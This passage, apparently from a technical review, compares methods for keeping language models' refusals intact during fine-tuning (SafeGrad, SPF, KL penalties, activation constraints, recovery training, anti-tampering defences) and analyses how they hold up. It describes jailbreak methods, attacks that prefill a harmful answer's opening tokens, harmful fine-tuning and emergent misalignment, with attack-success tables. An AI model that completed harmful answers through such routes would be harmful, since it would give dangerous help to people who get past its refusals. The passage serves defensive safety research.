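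They also built a more controlled toy version of the problem. The Gemma model was given a point on a plane and a trigger word, and had to name a colour. There were 15 triggers in each of seven categories: objects, animals, positive emotions, negative emotions, actions, foods, and random strings of letters and digits. For most categories, the right colour was orange or green, depending on the point's position. For random strings, it was green or blue. The model learned the whole rule, with 100% accuracy on new points and new triggers.

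The researchers then retrained it on nine positive-emotion words, each paired with 20 points, and changed the correct colours to blue and orange. The model learned the new rule for positive emotions, but its accuracy on every other category fell to zero. To repair this, they added one trigger from another category, such as a single food word, again with 20 points. The model got that word right but still failed on other foods and on the remaining categories. It had memorised the repair examples, which made up 10% of the data, as an exception.

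Repair data with five triggers from one category improved accuracy on other words in that category and sometimes in other categories. Objects, animals, actions and foods needed several triggers before the improvement spread. Accuracy on negative emotions was the hardest to recover, and adding more negative-emotion triggers rarely helped the other categories.

By contrast, a single random string restored much of the lost accuracy on unseen triggers. Azarbal and colleagues attribute this to random strings' distance in meaning from positive emotions, and the slow recovery of negative emotions fits that account. A model can presumably separate "kf4w6ec" from "happy" more easily than "sad" from "happy". This account concerns the distance between the behaviour to be kept and the new task, so it does not contradict the finding that protected examples should be close to the behaviour at risk.

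Another possible explanation is that random strings had their own colour rule from the beginning, so the model may have learned it as a separate case that one example could bring back. Random strings also look alike, whereas foods share only their meaning. Giving random strings the same rule as foods would test whether distance alone is enough. The toy model clearly demonstrates overfitting to a small repair set, but it is weaker evidence about semantic distance. The researchers say that it doesn't capture the full complexity of the real problem.

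### Is a KL penalty just a better kind of mixing?

A reader of the study was surprised by the large gap between the KL penalty and mixing. The reader argued that if the alignment answers came from the original model, a KL penalty would in effect just increase those answers' share of the training data. The reader also asked how HHH answers could make a model less aligned.

The argument has a simple mathematical basis. Let π₀ be the original model and π_θ the model in training. If the answers are samples from π₀, the expected loss from training on them is

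E[−log π_θ(*y* | *x*)] = KL(π₀ ‖ π_θ) + H(π₀),

where H(π₀), the entropy of the original model's answers, does not change during training. Both losses therefore have the same gradient on average. The KL loss may still be less noisy, because it uses the full distribution at each token instead of the one token that happened to be sampled.

Azarbal and colleagues replied that their HHH answers had not come from the model. Mixing therefore taught the model the patterns of that dataset, while the KL penalty held it to its original behaviour on the same prompts. Some of the answers were also poor, because they came from a preference dataset, where the preferred answer only has to be better than its alternative. The researchers agreed that repeating the experiment with answers sampled from the original model would be valuable.

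Their KL penalty is also computed in the other direction, from the fine-tuned model to the original, so the equality would not hold exactly even with sampled answers. In the example with "I", "Sorry" and "Sure", the penalty would be 0.76 instead of SafeGrad's 0.50. This direction puts more weight on tokens that are likely under the fine-tuned model but were very unlikely under the original, such as "Sure".

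Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, ran an experiment close to the one the reader wanted. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets, with insecure code or harmful legal, medical or security advice, and added 5% of benign instruction examples. In some runs the answers came with the dataset, and in others the original model wrote them. They then asked open-ended questions and had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers. The table averages their results over the four datasets:

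| Protection | Misaligned on general questions | Misaligned in the trained domain | Incoherent on general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| Random benign examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| Benign prompts, original model's answers | 1.9% | 36.6% | 14.5% |
| Selected examples | 2.3% | 36.4% | 17.0% |
| Selected examples, without refusals | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |
| KL penalty on the fine-tuning data | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
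| Penalty on activation changes (LDIFS) | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |

A high rate in the middle column is good here, because it means the model learned the narrow task. Using the original model's answers reduced incoherent answers but made little difference to misalignment, which fell on two datasets and rose slightly on the other two. The wording of the answers therefore doesn't seem to explain much of the protection in this setting, though each figure comes from a single run per dataset.

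Mixing worked well here, unlike in the medical experiment. The amount of alignment data was similar, about 270 examples compared with about 300, so the examples themselves probably explain the difference. Kaczér and colleagues drew theirs from a broad range of harmless requests. Azarbal and colleagues had only 221 unique HHH examples, and they got better results from mixing when they switched to a more diverse safety dataset. Kaczér and colleagues also called an answer misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so they did not count mildly bad answers that would have counted against mixing in the other study.

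Kaczér and colleagues applied the KL penalty to the fine-tuning data itself, whereas SafeGrad computes its KL loss on separate protected prompts, so the KL row does not test SafeGrad's loss. Their penalty also hindered the learning the customer wanted. In another test, they redefined arithmetic operators and asked the model to simplify expressions under the new meanings. Plain fine-tuning reached between 30% and 38% accuracy, but with the KL penalty the model scored 0% or 1%. The penalty did no such damage on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, where accuracy was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% with plain fine-tuning. SafeGrad's use of separate prompts should interfere less with unusual tasks.

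### Choosing examples that register the damage

Kaczér and colleagues also looked for examples that would protect better than a random sample. They deliberately trained some misaligned models and compared their losses on each candidate answer with the aligned model's loss. For a candidate *d*, the score was

score(*d*) = (L_misaligned(*d*) − L_aligned(*d*)) / (L_aligned(*d*) + ε),

where ε is a small number that keeps answers with very low losses from dominating the ranking. A high score means that the example's loss rises when a model becomes misaligned. This is a sensible test for a proxy, because an example whose loss stays low in a misaligned model can't give much warning of misalignment. The misaligned models came from different domains than the one under test, so the selection didn't depend on having seen the customer's data.

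Many of the highest-scoring answers were refusals. Using the highest-scoring answers protected the 7-billion-parameter model no better than using a random sample, and it was clearly worse for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. In the larger model, misalignment on general questions averaged 30.3% without protection, 11.3% with the highest-scoring answers and 5.2% with random ones. Removing refusals with a keyword filter lowered the 11.3% to 4.5%.

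Refusals can thus be a sensitive indicator of misalignment without being good examples for preventing it. A likely reason is that this test measured answers to ordinary questions, and a model can learn to refuse more often without changing those answers. Refusals may still be good examples for protecting refusals, but the result suggests that a developer who cares about broader behaviour should include harmless requests with good answers in the protected set. The KL penalty did better still in the larger model, at 2.8%, but again greatly reduced performance on the narrow task.

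### Protecting activations instead of outputs

A developer can also put the constraint inside the model, on the activations that lead to an answer. The methods differ in how much of the activations they try to hold steady:

| Method | What it constrains | Behaviour tested |
|---|---|---|
| Azarbal and colleagues' activation penalty | Activations on the alignment examples, at every layer | Emergent misalignment and sycophancy |
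| LDIFS | Activations at every fifth layer | Emergent misalignment |
| SAGE | Changes along estimated refusal directions | Answers to harmful requests |
| FW-SSR | Changes along 32 directions at each chosen layer | Refusals and harmful answers by guard models |

The activation penalty was promising against sycophancy, whereas LDIFS had almost no effect on emergent misalignment. This is surprising because both penalise the squared distance between the original and fine-tuned activations. The LDIFS penalty may have been too weak to affect training. Kaczér and colleagues found that it gave nearly the same results at weights from 0.01 to 1.0, and that the model learned the bad behaviour in the trained domain as well as it did without protection. If the penalty was too weak, the experiment provides little evidence about constraints on activations in general.

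SAGE, short for Safety-Aware Gated Editing, leaves the original weights frozen. In *Safe Downstream Adaptation of LLMs via Refusal-Orthogonal Gated Editing*, the method first estimates which directions in the activations control refusal. It then learns small changes to the activations that improve task performance, all kept at right angles to those directions. *Refusal-Orthogonal Gated Editing for Safer Localized LLM Adaptation* reports tests of the method on science questions and yes-or-no reading questions with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Task accuracy was competitive, and attack success rates on three sets of harmful requests were consistently lower than with either standard fine-tuning of a small set of weights or the same kind of edits without the right-angle constraint.

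The second comparison is more informative because it isolates the effect of the refusal constraint. However, SAGE's guarantee is local. Suppose an activation has two parts, *r* for refusal and *u* for everything else. An edit that changes only *u* leaves *r* intact at that layer, but if the next layer computes its refusal signal as *r* + 0.5*u*, the edit changes refusal there. Gradient projection has the same weakness. In *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of defences that constrain either weights or activations without considering how the two act together.

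### A test on guard models

FW-SSR, or Fisher-Weighted Safety Subspace Regularization, protects *guard models*, which screen requests before they reach another model. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, built its protected set from 38 distinct harmful prompts and 20 harmless ones. At each chosen layer, they took 32 directions from the original model's activations on these prompts and held them fixed throughout training. The penalty is

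L = E Σ_ℓ ‖*w*_ℓ ⊙ *U*_ℓ(*h*_ℓ(*x*; θ) − *h*_ℓ(*x*; θ₀))‖²,

where *h*_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ, *U*_ℓ holds the 32 directions, *w*_ℓ gives each direction a weight, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A separate factor strengthens the whole penalty when its gradient conflicts with the task gradient and weakens it when they agree.

The directions are less specific to safety than the name suggests. Hossain and colleagues make the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts the dominant direction, but the others largely capture variation among prompts of the same kind. The "Fisher" weights also measure how large the activations are along each direction, not how strongly the model's output depends on it.

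The researchers fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 everyday instructions, then counted refusals to 20 harmful prompts by searching for keywords:

| Guard model | Original | Unprotected | FW-SSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0-2B | 85% | 0% | 75% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 20% |

Each prompt accounts for five percentage points, so the results for the last two models are weak evidence. A keyword search for refusals is also an odd test of a guard model, whose job is to label requests. Before any fine-tuning, the search classed only 5% of LlamaGuard's outputs as refusals and 90% as ambiguous. None of the reported measures shows how often the guards wrongly flag harmless requests.

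Granite Guardian's fall from 85% to zero may reflect a breakdown of the whole model, not just its safety behaviour. After unprotected fine-tuning, all its outputs were ambiguous, the distance between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts was 0.00, and the similarity to its original activations was also 0.00. Hossain and colleagues interpret this as a collapse of the model's safety representation, but a failed training run could produce the same zeros, and they report no score on an ordinary task that would rule that out.

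The researchers tested WildGuard more thoroughly, on four public benchmarks, with LlamaGuard as the judge. The attack success rate was 9.2% originally, 17.1% after unprotected fine-tuning and 3.6% with FW-SSR. The rate fell on all four benchmarks, which is better evidence that the protection extends beyond the 38 harmful prompts. In one category, physical harm, the rate rose from zero to 10%, which the researchers attribute to thin coverage of that category in the protected set. Each category appears to have only 10 or 16 prompts, so this rise probably comes from a single answer.

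WildGuard's results also raise doubts about how the method works. The average movement of its activations within the protected directions was 17.21 without protection and 17.17 with FW-SSR, so the penalty barely changed the quantity it is meant to limit, even though the model's behaviour improved. During unprotected fine-tuning, a standard measure of how well the model's activations separate harmful from harmless prompts rose slightly, from 0.97 to 1.01, while refusals fell from 35% to 5%.

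## Does protection carry over to jailbreaks?

A harmful request on a new topic usually still states its purpose openly, so it gives the model much the same cues to refuse as the protected prompts did. A jailbreak keeps the topic but changes how the request is presented, which weakens those cues. Jailbreaks therefore test how much the cues can weaken before the model stops refusing.

For an invented example, suppose a model gives each request a refusal score *z* and refuses with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). A plain harmful request scores 5, and a jailbreak version of it scores 1. The table shows the chance of refusal when training lowers or raises both scores by 2:

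| Request | Original | Scores lowered by 2 | Scores raised by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 99.3% | 95.3% | 99.9% |
| Jailbreak | 73.1% | 26.9% | 95.3% |

When both scores fall, the loss on the plain request rises by only 0.04, but the jailbreak goes from usually failing to usually working. Conversely, modestly strengthening plain refusals could make the model much more resistant to jailbreaks. Both conclusions depend on the two scores moving together. If the model relies on different weights to refuse the disguised request, the score for that request can fall while the score for the plain request stays the same.

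### SPF against eight attack methods

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their three models on database queries for five epochs, then tested them on direct requests and eight kinds of jailbreak. The table gives attack success rates for two of the models. All the jailbreak rows except role-play are named after published attack methods.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B original | Unprotected | SPF | Mistral-7B original | Unprotected | SPF |
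|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.5% | 28.5% | 0.0% | 23.6% | 34.5% | 4.2% |
| Role-play | 2.5% | 37.0% | 0.6% | 42.6% | 56.4% | 7.6% |
| GCG | 21.6% | 58.8% | 5.2% | 69.8% | 92.2% | 10.4% |
| AutoDAN | 2.0% | 61.5% | 0.5% | 72.5% | 95.7% | 13.2% |
| PAIR | 16.6% | 45.1% | 2.4% | 61.1% | 80.6% | 10.8% |
| PAP | 28.5% | 77.8% | 5.4% | 70.5% | 93.0% | 12.4% |
| TAP | 9.3% | 25.5% | 2.1% | 69.8% | 92.1% | 12.4% |
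| DRA | 73.5% | 100% | 17.6% | 92.5% | 100% | 16.4% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 36.6% | 100% | 12.9% | 96.9% | 100% | 33.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data made every attack more successful. With SPF, attack success rates were lower than for the original models in every row. The same was true of Qwen2.5-7B, where the protected rates ranged from 1.5% to 25.8%. DRA still succeeded against the protected Llama model more than one time in six, although that model looked perfectly safe when tested only with direct requests. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded against the protected Mistral model one time in three.

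As with direct requests, jailbreak success rates below the original model's could mean that refusals became stronger, which would leave more safety margin, or that the model became too ready to refuse anything unusual. Zhang and colleagues did not test harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

The figures are also more regular than they should be. In all six rows from role-play to TAP, the unprotected rate is 1.32 times the original rate for Mistral and 1.44 times for Qwen. For Llama, it is 2.72 to 2.74 times the original rate in four of those six rows. SPF's rates are similarly regular, at about 18% of the original in most of Mistral's rows and 12% to 13% in eight of Qwen's nine.

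These attack methods are very different, and there is no obvious reason for fine-tuning to multiply their success rates by the same factor. If each rate comes from the 330 instructions in HEx-PHI, chance alone would typically shift many of the rates by two or three percentage points, enough to make the factors visibly different. Zhang and colleagues do not comment on the pattern. They also report two different rates, 27.0% and 21.8%, for unprotected Qwen on direct requests after the same training. There may be an innocent explanation, but until another group reruns these tests, the table is weak evidence for any claim about how much SPF helps against jailbreaks.

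### Adapted to the model or to the defence?

None of the attacks that Zhang and colleagues describe was designed around SPF, although they call their tests adaptive. An attacker can tune a prompt to one particular model without taking account of how the developer protected it. An attacker who knew that SPF protects a single question about safety checks would concentrate on whatever that question doesn't cover.

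It also matters which model the prompts were tuned on. A prompt tuned on the original model may fail on a protected one simply because the weights have changed, even if a freshly tuned prompt would work. A fair test would retune the prompts for each model, using the same amount of compute each time.

NeuronGuard has lower jailbreak rates than SPF. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B on film reviews, then tried five jailbreak methods on requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. They used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers and averaged the results over ten runs. NeuronGuard reduced the attacks' success rates from between 15% and 41% without a defence to at most 1%. The safety examples came from BeaverTails, so the protection carried over to requests from another source as well as to new wording.

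Projection may account for little of NeuronGuard's protection, because the method also trains directly on refusals. The comparison also omits the original models' rates, so it doesn't show how much of the undefended models' weakness came from fine-tuning. With NeuronGuard, accuracy on the customer's task fell from 93% to 92% on film reviews for the Llama model, and from 65% to 58% on mathematics for Qwen.

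Gao and colleagues designed two attacks with full knowledge of their defence, NeuronGuard. Both target the model's neurons, though, so they don't test NeuronGuard against prompts written to defeat it.

A safeguard can also do well against the threat it was built for and fail against another. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) raised attack success on safeguarded open-weight models from below 10% to between 16% and 96% without any harmful fine-tuning.

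### Refusals depend on their opening words

One reason for such failures may be where in an answer safety training has its effect. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that it mostly changes the first few tokens, which they call shallow safety alignment. (Xiangyu Qi also led the 2023 study that broke refusals with ten harmful examples.)

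Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to the 330 HEx-PHI instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7B's chat version began 96.7% of its answers with "I am unable". Answers that begin this way are much less likely to be harmful, even in models without safety training. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. Making its answers begin with "I cannot" cut the rate to 16.4%, and making them begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut it to 2.1%. For the Gemma base model, the longer opening cut the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%.

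A base model has presumably read many refusals and learned that text after "I apologize, but I cannot" seldom goes on to help. Safety training can therefore make a model's answers mostly safe just by making such an opening likely. To test whether it works this way, Qi and colleagues compared the chat and base models' probabilities at each token of harmful answers to the same instructions. The difference, measured as KL divergence, was much larger over the first few tokens than later.

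They attribute this to the training data. People who write example refusals don't write half a harmful answer and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful beginning that it could learn to recover from.

This exposes a blind spot in the proxy safety loss. Let *h*₁ be the first token of a harmful answer to prompt *x*, and let *h*₂, *h*₃ and so on be the rest. The probability of the whole answer is

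π(*h*₁ | *x*) × π(*h*₂, *h*₃, … | *x*, *h*₁).

If training reduces the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero, the model never gives that answer on its own, even if it would always complete the answer once the first token was supplied. The loss on complete refusals is low in this case because it covers only answers that start as refusals. Fine-tuning could change what the model does after a harmful opening without changing this loss.

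*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), an earlier version of the same paper, measured this weakness by starting Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers with the opening tokens of a harmful answer. The model went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time after five such tokens and 57.0% of the time after 40.

Safety tests that check only for refusal phrases have the same problem. An answer can begin with "I cannot recommend this" and then give the dangerous steps, or begin helpfully and stop before giving any. A keyword search misclassifies both, so a jailbreak test needs a judge that reads the whole answer.

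The model may still detect harm well after the opening of its answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that internal signs of harmfulness grow clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. They are clearest in the model's activations when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and measure there. So the shallowness seems to lie more in what the model writes than in what it represents, much as DataShield found after benign fine-tuning.

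### Holding the opening tokens in place

Fine-tuning on harmful data also changes the start of a model's responses most. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and found the largest losses and gradients at the first few token positions, where the training answers differed most from the model's usual refusals. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

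They therefore designed a fine-tuning loss that limits change at chosen token positions. For a training answer *y* to prompt *x*, it is

−Σₜ (2/βₜ) log σ( βₜ log [ π_θ(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎) / π_aligned(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎) ] ),

where π_aligned is the original chat model, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), and βₜ sets how strictly the loss holds position *t* in place. Its gradient is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient with each token's contribution multiplied by a weight. If *q*ₜ is the number of times more likely the token has become since the start, the weight works out as

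*w*ₜ = 2 / (1 + *q*ₜ^βₜ).

The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely. How fast it shrinks depends on βₜ:

| Change in the token's probability | Weight when β = 2 | Weight when β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Doubled | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| Ten times as likely | 0.02 | 0.89 |

When β is large for the first few positions and small afterwards, training almost stops raising the probability of a new opening once it is several times as likely as before, while the rest of the answer trains nearly as usual. If "Sure" starts with a probability of 0.001, the gradients weaken rapidly as a customer's data raises it towards 0.01.

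Unlike gradient projection, this method needs no protected set, only the customer's data and the original model's probabilities, so it cannot overfit to a few safety prompts. But it treats harmful and harmless openings alike, which could slow learning on a task whose answers start with words to which the original model gave low probability.

Qi and colleagues report that the loss makes safety more persistent under fine-tuning attacks. That result supports their account of why refusals fail, but the loss does not fix the weakness after the opening. The original Llama model already continued 42.1% of harmful answers from their fifth token, and keeping the first five positions unchanged would not lower that figure. The loss barely constrains later positions, so harmful data could still teach the model to continue such answers more readily. A test that lets the model write its own opening would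 miss this, because the protected opening would keep most of those answers safe.

Zhang and colleagues compared SPF with a method from the same paper, which they call DeepAlign. After five epochs on 100 harmful examples, it had lower attack success than SPF on two of the three models:

| Model | DeepAlign | SPF |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% | 1.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 10.5% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.9% | 12.4% |

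These rates are for direct requests, and it is unclear which method produced them. The description of DeepAlign matches the loss that constrains opening tokens, but the formula and the 256 safety examples match another of the paper's methods, which trains the model to recover from a bad start.

### Teaching the model to refuse later

The recovery method starts with a harmful prompt *x*, a harmful answer *h* and a refusal *r*. The model sees the prompt and the first *k* tokens of the harmful answer, and learns to continue with the refusal. The loss for one example is

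−log π_θ(*r* | *x*, *h*₁, …, *h*ₖ).

Qi and colleagues set *k* to zero half the time, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise chose it at random between 1 and 100. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 such examples, together with everyday instructions and the original model's own answers to them. Attack success changed as follows:

| Test | Original | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
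| Five harmful tokens already in the answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Forty harmful tokens already in the answer | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, requests from HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, requests from AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The model became much better at stopping, which it was trained to do, and about two to three times as resistant to an attack it was not trained against. Half the safety examples were ordinary refusals, so some of this gain could come from extra safety training of any kind. The model's answers to everyday instructions beat those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down slightly from 51.8%.

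Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran part of the missing comparison in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*. They trained models with DPO, with and without harmful beginnings in the data. The models trained without them tended to become more vulnerable as the harmful beginning got longer, so the extra examples seem to matter.

Their own method, DOOR, adds a second term to the recovery loss:

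−log π_θ(*r* | *x*, *h*₁, …, *h*ₖ) − (2/β) log σ( −β log [ π_θ(*h* | *x*) / π_ref(*h* | *x*) ] ).

The second term lowers the probability of the harmful answer relative to a reference model. DPO also acts on both answers, but it mainly widens the gap between them, so it does less to make refusals likelier once the gap is wide. Suppose the refusal has become ten times as likely as in the reference model and the harmful answer a tenth as likely. With β at 0.5, as in the experiments, DPO's effective push on the refusal falls from 0.5 to about 0.09. According to Zhao and colleagues' analysis, DOOR's push stays at 1.

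The W-DOOR variant gives more weight to tokens that shift an answer towards refusal, such as "cannot". It finds them by comparing each token's probability in a safety-trained model and in the reference model. A token that is 32 times as likely in the safety-trained model as in the reference model gets twice the weight of one that is equally likely in both.

The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B. The multi-turn test spreads a harmful request over several turns of a conversation. Representation Rerouting, a method from another group, changes the model's internal activations to block harmful output.

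| Training | Harmful beginning | GCG | AutoDAN | Several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 52.1% |
| Recovery examples only | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 51.1% |
| DPO with harmful beginnings | 21.0% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 52.1% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 48.9% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 44.7% |
| Representation Rerouting | 33.8% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 21.3% |

DOOR cut the first rate by nine tenths and the GCG and AutoDAN rates by half or more, but it barely helped in longer conversations. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because the training data contained no such conversations. DOOR also made little difference in longer conversations with Gemma-2-2B, lowering attack success from 55.4% to 52.5%, although W-DOOR lowered it to 34.7%.

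Zhao and colleagues conclude that how well a model handles answers with a harmful beginning is a reliable measure of its overall robustness. Their own family of methods does rank similarly across the attacks. Representation Rerouting is an exception. It has by far the worst result of the trained models on this test (first column) but the best against the other three attacks, so a developer who relied on this test alone would reject it.

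These gains did not come from a general loss of ability. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, accuracy fell from 57.7% to 56.5% with DOOR and 57.3% with W-DOOR. The refusal rate on XSTest, a test of over-refusal, went from 40.9% to 40.7% with DOOR and 44.0% with W-DOOR. The paper gives the same two figures, 40.7% and 44.0%, for the trained Gemma models, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

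Other training methods can also extend refusals beyond the opening of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. Across three models, suppression between positions 20 and 100 averaged 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with a staged form of training. The paper links this stronger suppression to better resistance when an answer has already begun unsafely.

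None of this training uses gradient projection, but a projection method could compute its safety gradient from the same losses. SPF could replace its one protected example with a refusal that follows the first tokens of a harmful answer, and SafeGrad could add such examples to its protected set. According to the first-order formula, protecting ordinary refusals helps protect these later refusals only to the extent that their gradients are similar. The jailbreak tests for SPF and NeuronGuard don't show how similar they are, because neither includes answers that have already started harmfully.

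## Does protection last through longer or later fine-tuning?

Most of the tests so far examined a model after one protected run of moderate length. A provider may need a longer run, with the method still correcting every step, or someone may later train the finished model again without protection. These two cases need separate evidence, because a model that stays safe through a long protected run could still quickly stop refusing harmful requests in an unprotected one.

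### Longer runs with protection on

Zhang and colleagues tested how four earlier defences hold up as training continues. One of them, BackdoorAlign, puts a secret trigger into its safety examples, and the provider then adds the trigger to users' prompts. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the HEx-PHI instructions, as judged by the HarmBench classifier:

| Method | Harmful data, 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 20 epochs | Database queries, 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 20 epochs |
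|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 95.5% | 97.6% | 100% | 28.5% | 36.4% | 45.0% |
| Safety examples mixed in | 25.4% | 36.3% | 64.7% | 20.0% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Lisa | 12.0% | 26.5% | 55.8% | 14.8% | 21.2% | 32.4% |
| BackdoorAlign | 10.0% | 15.4% | 46.3% | 12.6% | 18.5% | 28.9% |
| DeepAlign | 4.6% | 10.8% | 26.4% | 10.8% | 16.0% | 25.0% |

All four defences weakened. On database queries, they lowered the rate in the first five epochs but did little to slow its rise after that. Between epochs 5 and 20, the rate rose by 14 to 19 points with a defence and by 16.5 points without one.

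The runs on harmful data were short, even at 20 epochs. Zhang and colleagues report a batch size of 64, so 100 examples take two steps per epoch, or about 40 steps in 20 epochs. DeepAlign's rate therefore rose almost sixfold in about 30 extra steps. By comparison, 20 epochs of training on mathematics take more than 2,300 steps.

SPF did not erode in this way. Zhang and colleagues report that its attack success rate quickly approaches zero on all three datasets as training continues, while the Llama model's mathematics accuracy stays above 84%. This is easy to believe for mathematics and database queries, where the rates were already low after five epochs, but harder to believe for harmful data. Few training steps on harmful data should happen to strengthen refusals, and the rates for Mistral and Qwen had barely changed after five epochs on it. The five-epoch results support the more modest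 claim that SPF kept refusals at about their original level.

Yi and colleagues tested SafeGrad over about 1,000 fine-tuning steps with a quarter of the customer's examples harmful. The harmful score (the percentage of unsafe answers) stayed low throughout and ended at 4.2, while models trained with SafeInstr and Lisa under the same conditions became steadily less safe. When only 5% of the examples were harmful, the scores for these older methods stayed stable too. Long training thus seems to do most damage when the data strongly trains the model not to refuse and the defence does not strengthen in response.

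But correcting every step is not always enough. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) trained a model on data that teaches an "evil" persona. Removing the part of the gradient along a direction associated with that persona barely lowered the model's score for evil behaviour, from 90.0 after ordinary training to 89.6. Adding a special prompt to the training examples lowered the score to 1.2, and to 1.1 when combined with the gradient removal. The experiment tested a different behaviour from refusal and a different projection from SafeGrad's or SPF's, but it shows that a model can learn a behaviour through other directions even when training never moves along the blocked one.

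### What remains when protection stops

Gradient projection changes how updates are calculated during training. The finished model contains the resulting weights, but not the projection rule or the protected set. If someone else continues training it with an ordinary optimiser, nothing checks whether the new gradients conflict with safety.

A small invented example shows how little a protected run may change. Suppose a model has two weights, *x* and *y*, which both start at zero. The safety loss is *x*, and the task loss is

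½(*x* − 3)² + ½(*y* − 2)².

Plain training moves *x* towards 3, which raises the safety loss. Projection holds *x* at zero and lets *y* move to 2. If training then continues without projection, the task gradient on *x* is the same as it was at the start. After one unit of training time (the number of steps times the step size), *x* reaches about 1.9, as it would have without the protected run.

SafeGrad would leave some margin, because it also trains on the safety loss. With ρ = 1, five units of protected training would move *x* to −5. If training then continued without protection, *x* would return to zero after about one unit, because the task gradient in this example grows with *x*'s distance from 3. Real networks may behave differently, but such a margin delays the loss of refusals without preventing it.

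Yi and colleagues' measurements suggest that the conflict between the task and safety gradients can persist in practice. At the 25% harmful ratio, their similarity, measured before each SafeGrad correction, stayed negative throughout the run. SafeGrad removed the conflict from the updates, but the customer's data kept producing it. If the customer continued training on the same data without protection, the first steps would probably raise the safety loss.

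A direct test of whether protection lasts would be to fine-tune a model with projection, fine-tune it again without it, and compare the result with a model that was never fine-tuned with projection. Neither Yi and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues did this, and no such test of a projection method seems to have appeared by October 2026. Both groups designed their methods for providers who control training. In Zhang and colleagues' setting, the attacker can upload any data but cannot change the loss or the optimiser. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) proposes a defence for models whose weights an attacker holds. It excludes methods that work during fine-tuning from its comparison on the grounds that such an attacker can trivially get around them.

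A developer who plans to release the weights needs a defence that does its work beforehand and leaves the model harder to retrain. Zhang and colleagues compared two such defences, RepNoise and Vaccine, with SPF. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and harmful data for five epochs:

| Defence | When it acts | Attack success | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 97.4% | 84.9% |
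| RepNoise | Before fine-tuning | 35.2% | 79.4% |
| Vaccine | Before fine-tuning | 27.4% | 80.5% |
| SPF | During fine-tuning | 0.0% | 84.7% |

The two earlier defences kept much of their effect even though the fine-tuning run itself was unprotected. They protected less well than SPF and reduced accuracy more, as one might expect of defences designed without knowledge of the later training.

### Fifteen defences and four kinds of loss

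*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys fifteen defences that developers can apply before releasing a model. Twelve use what the survey calls *anchoring*, which tries to stop an attacker's training from making the model harmful. The other three, CTRAP, SEAM and SDD, use *self-destruction*, which may let harmful training succeed but is meant to make that training ruin the model's general abilities.

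The survey reduces the fifteen to four templates for the defender's training loss. In the formulas, L_align is the loss on refusals and ordinary tasks together, and L_c is the loss on ordinary tasks alone. L_h, which the attacker wants to lower, is the loss on compliant answers to harmful requests. D_h and D_c are sets of harmful and ordinary examples, and λ, α and β are weights the developer chooses.

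| Template | Loss the defender minimises | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Robust region | max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ), plus λL_c(θ) | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, AntiDote, LoX |
| Information removal | L_align(θ) − βL_h(θ) + αR_purge(θ; D_h) | RepNoise, KT-IPA |
| Look-ahead | L_align(θ) + λR(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ; D_h) | Booster, Antibody, MLAC, TAR, CTRAP, KT-IPA |
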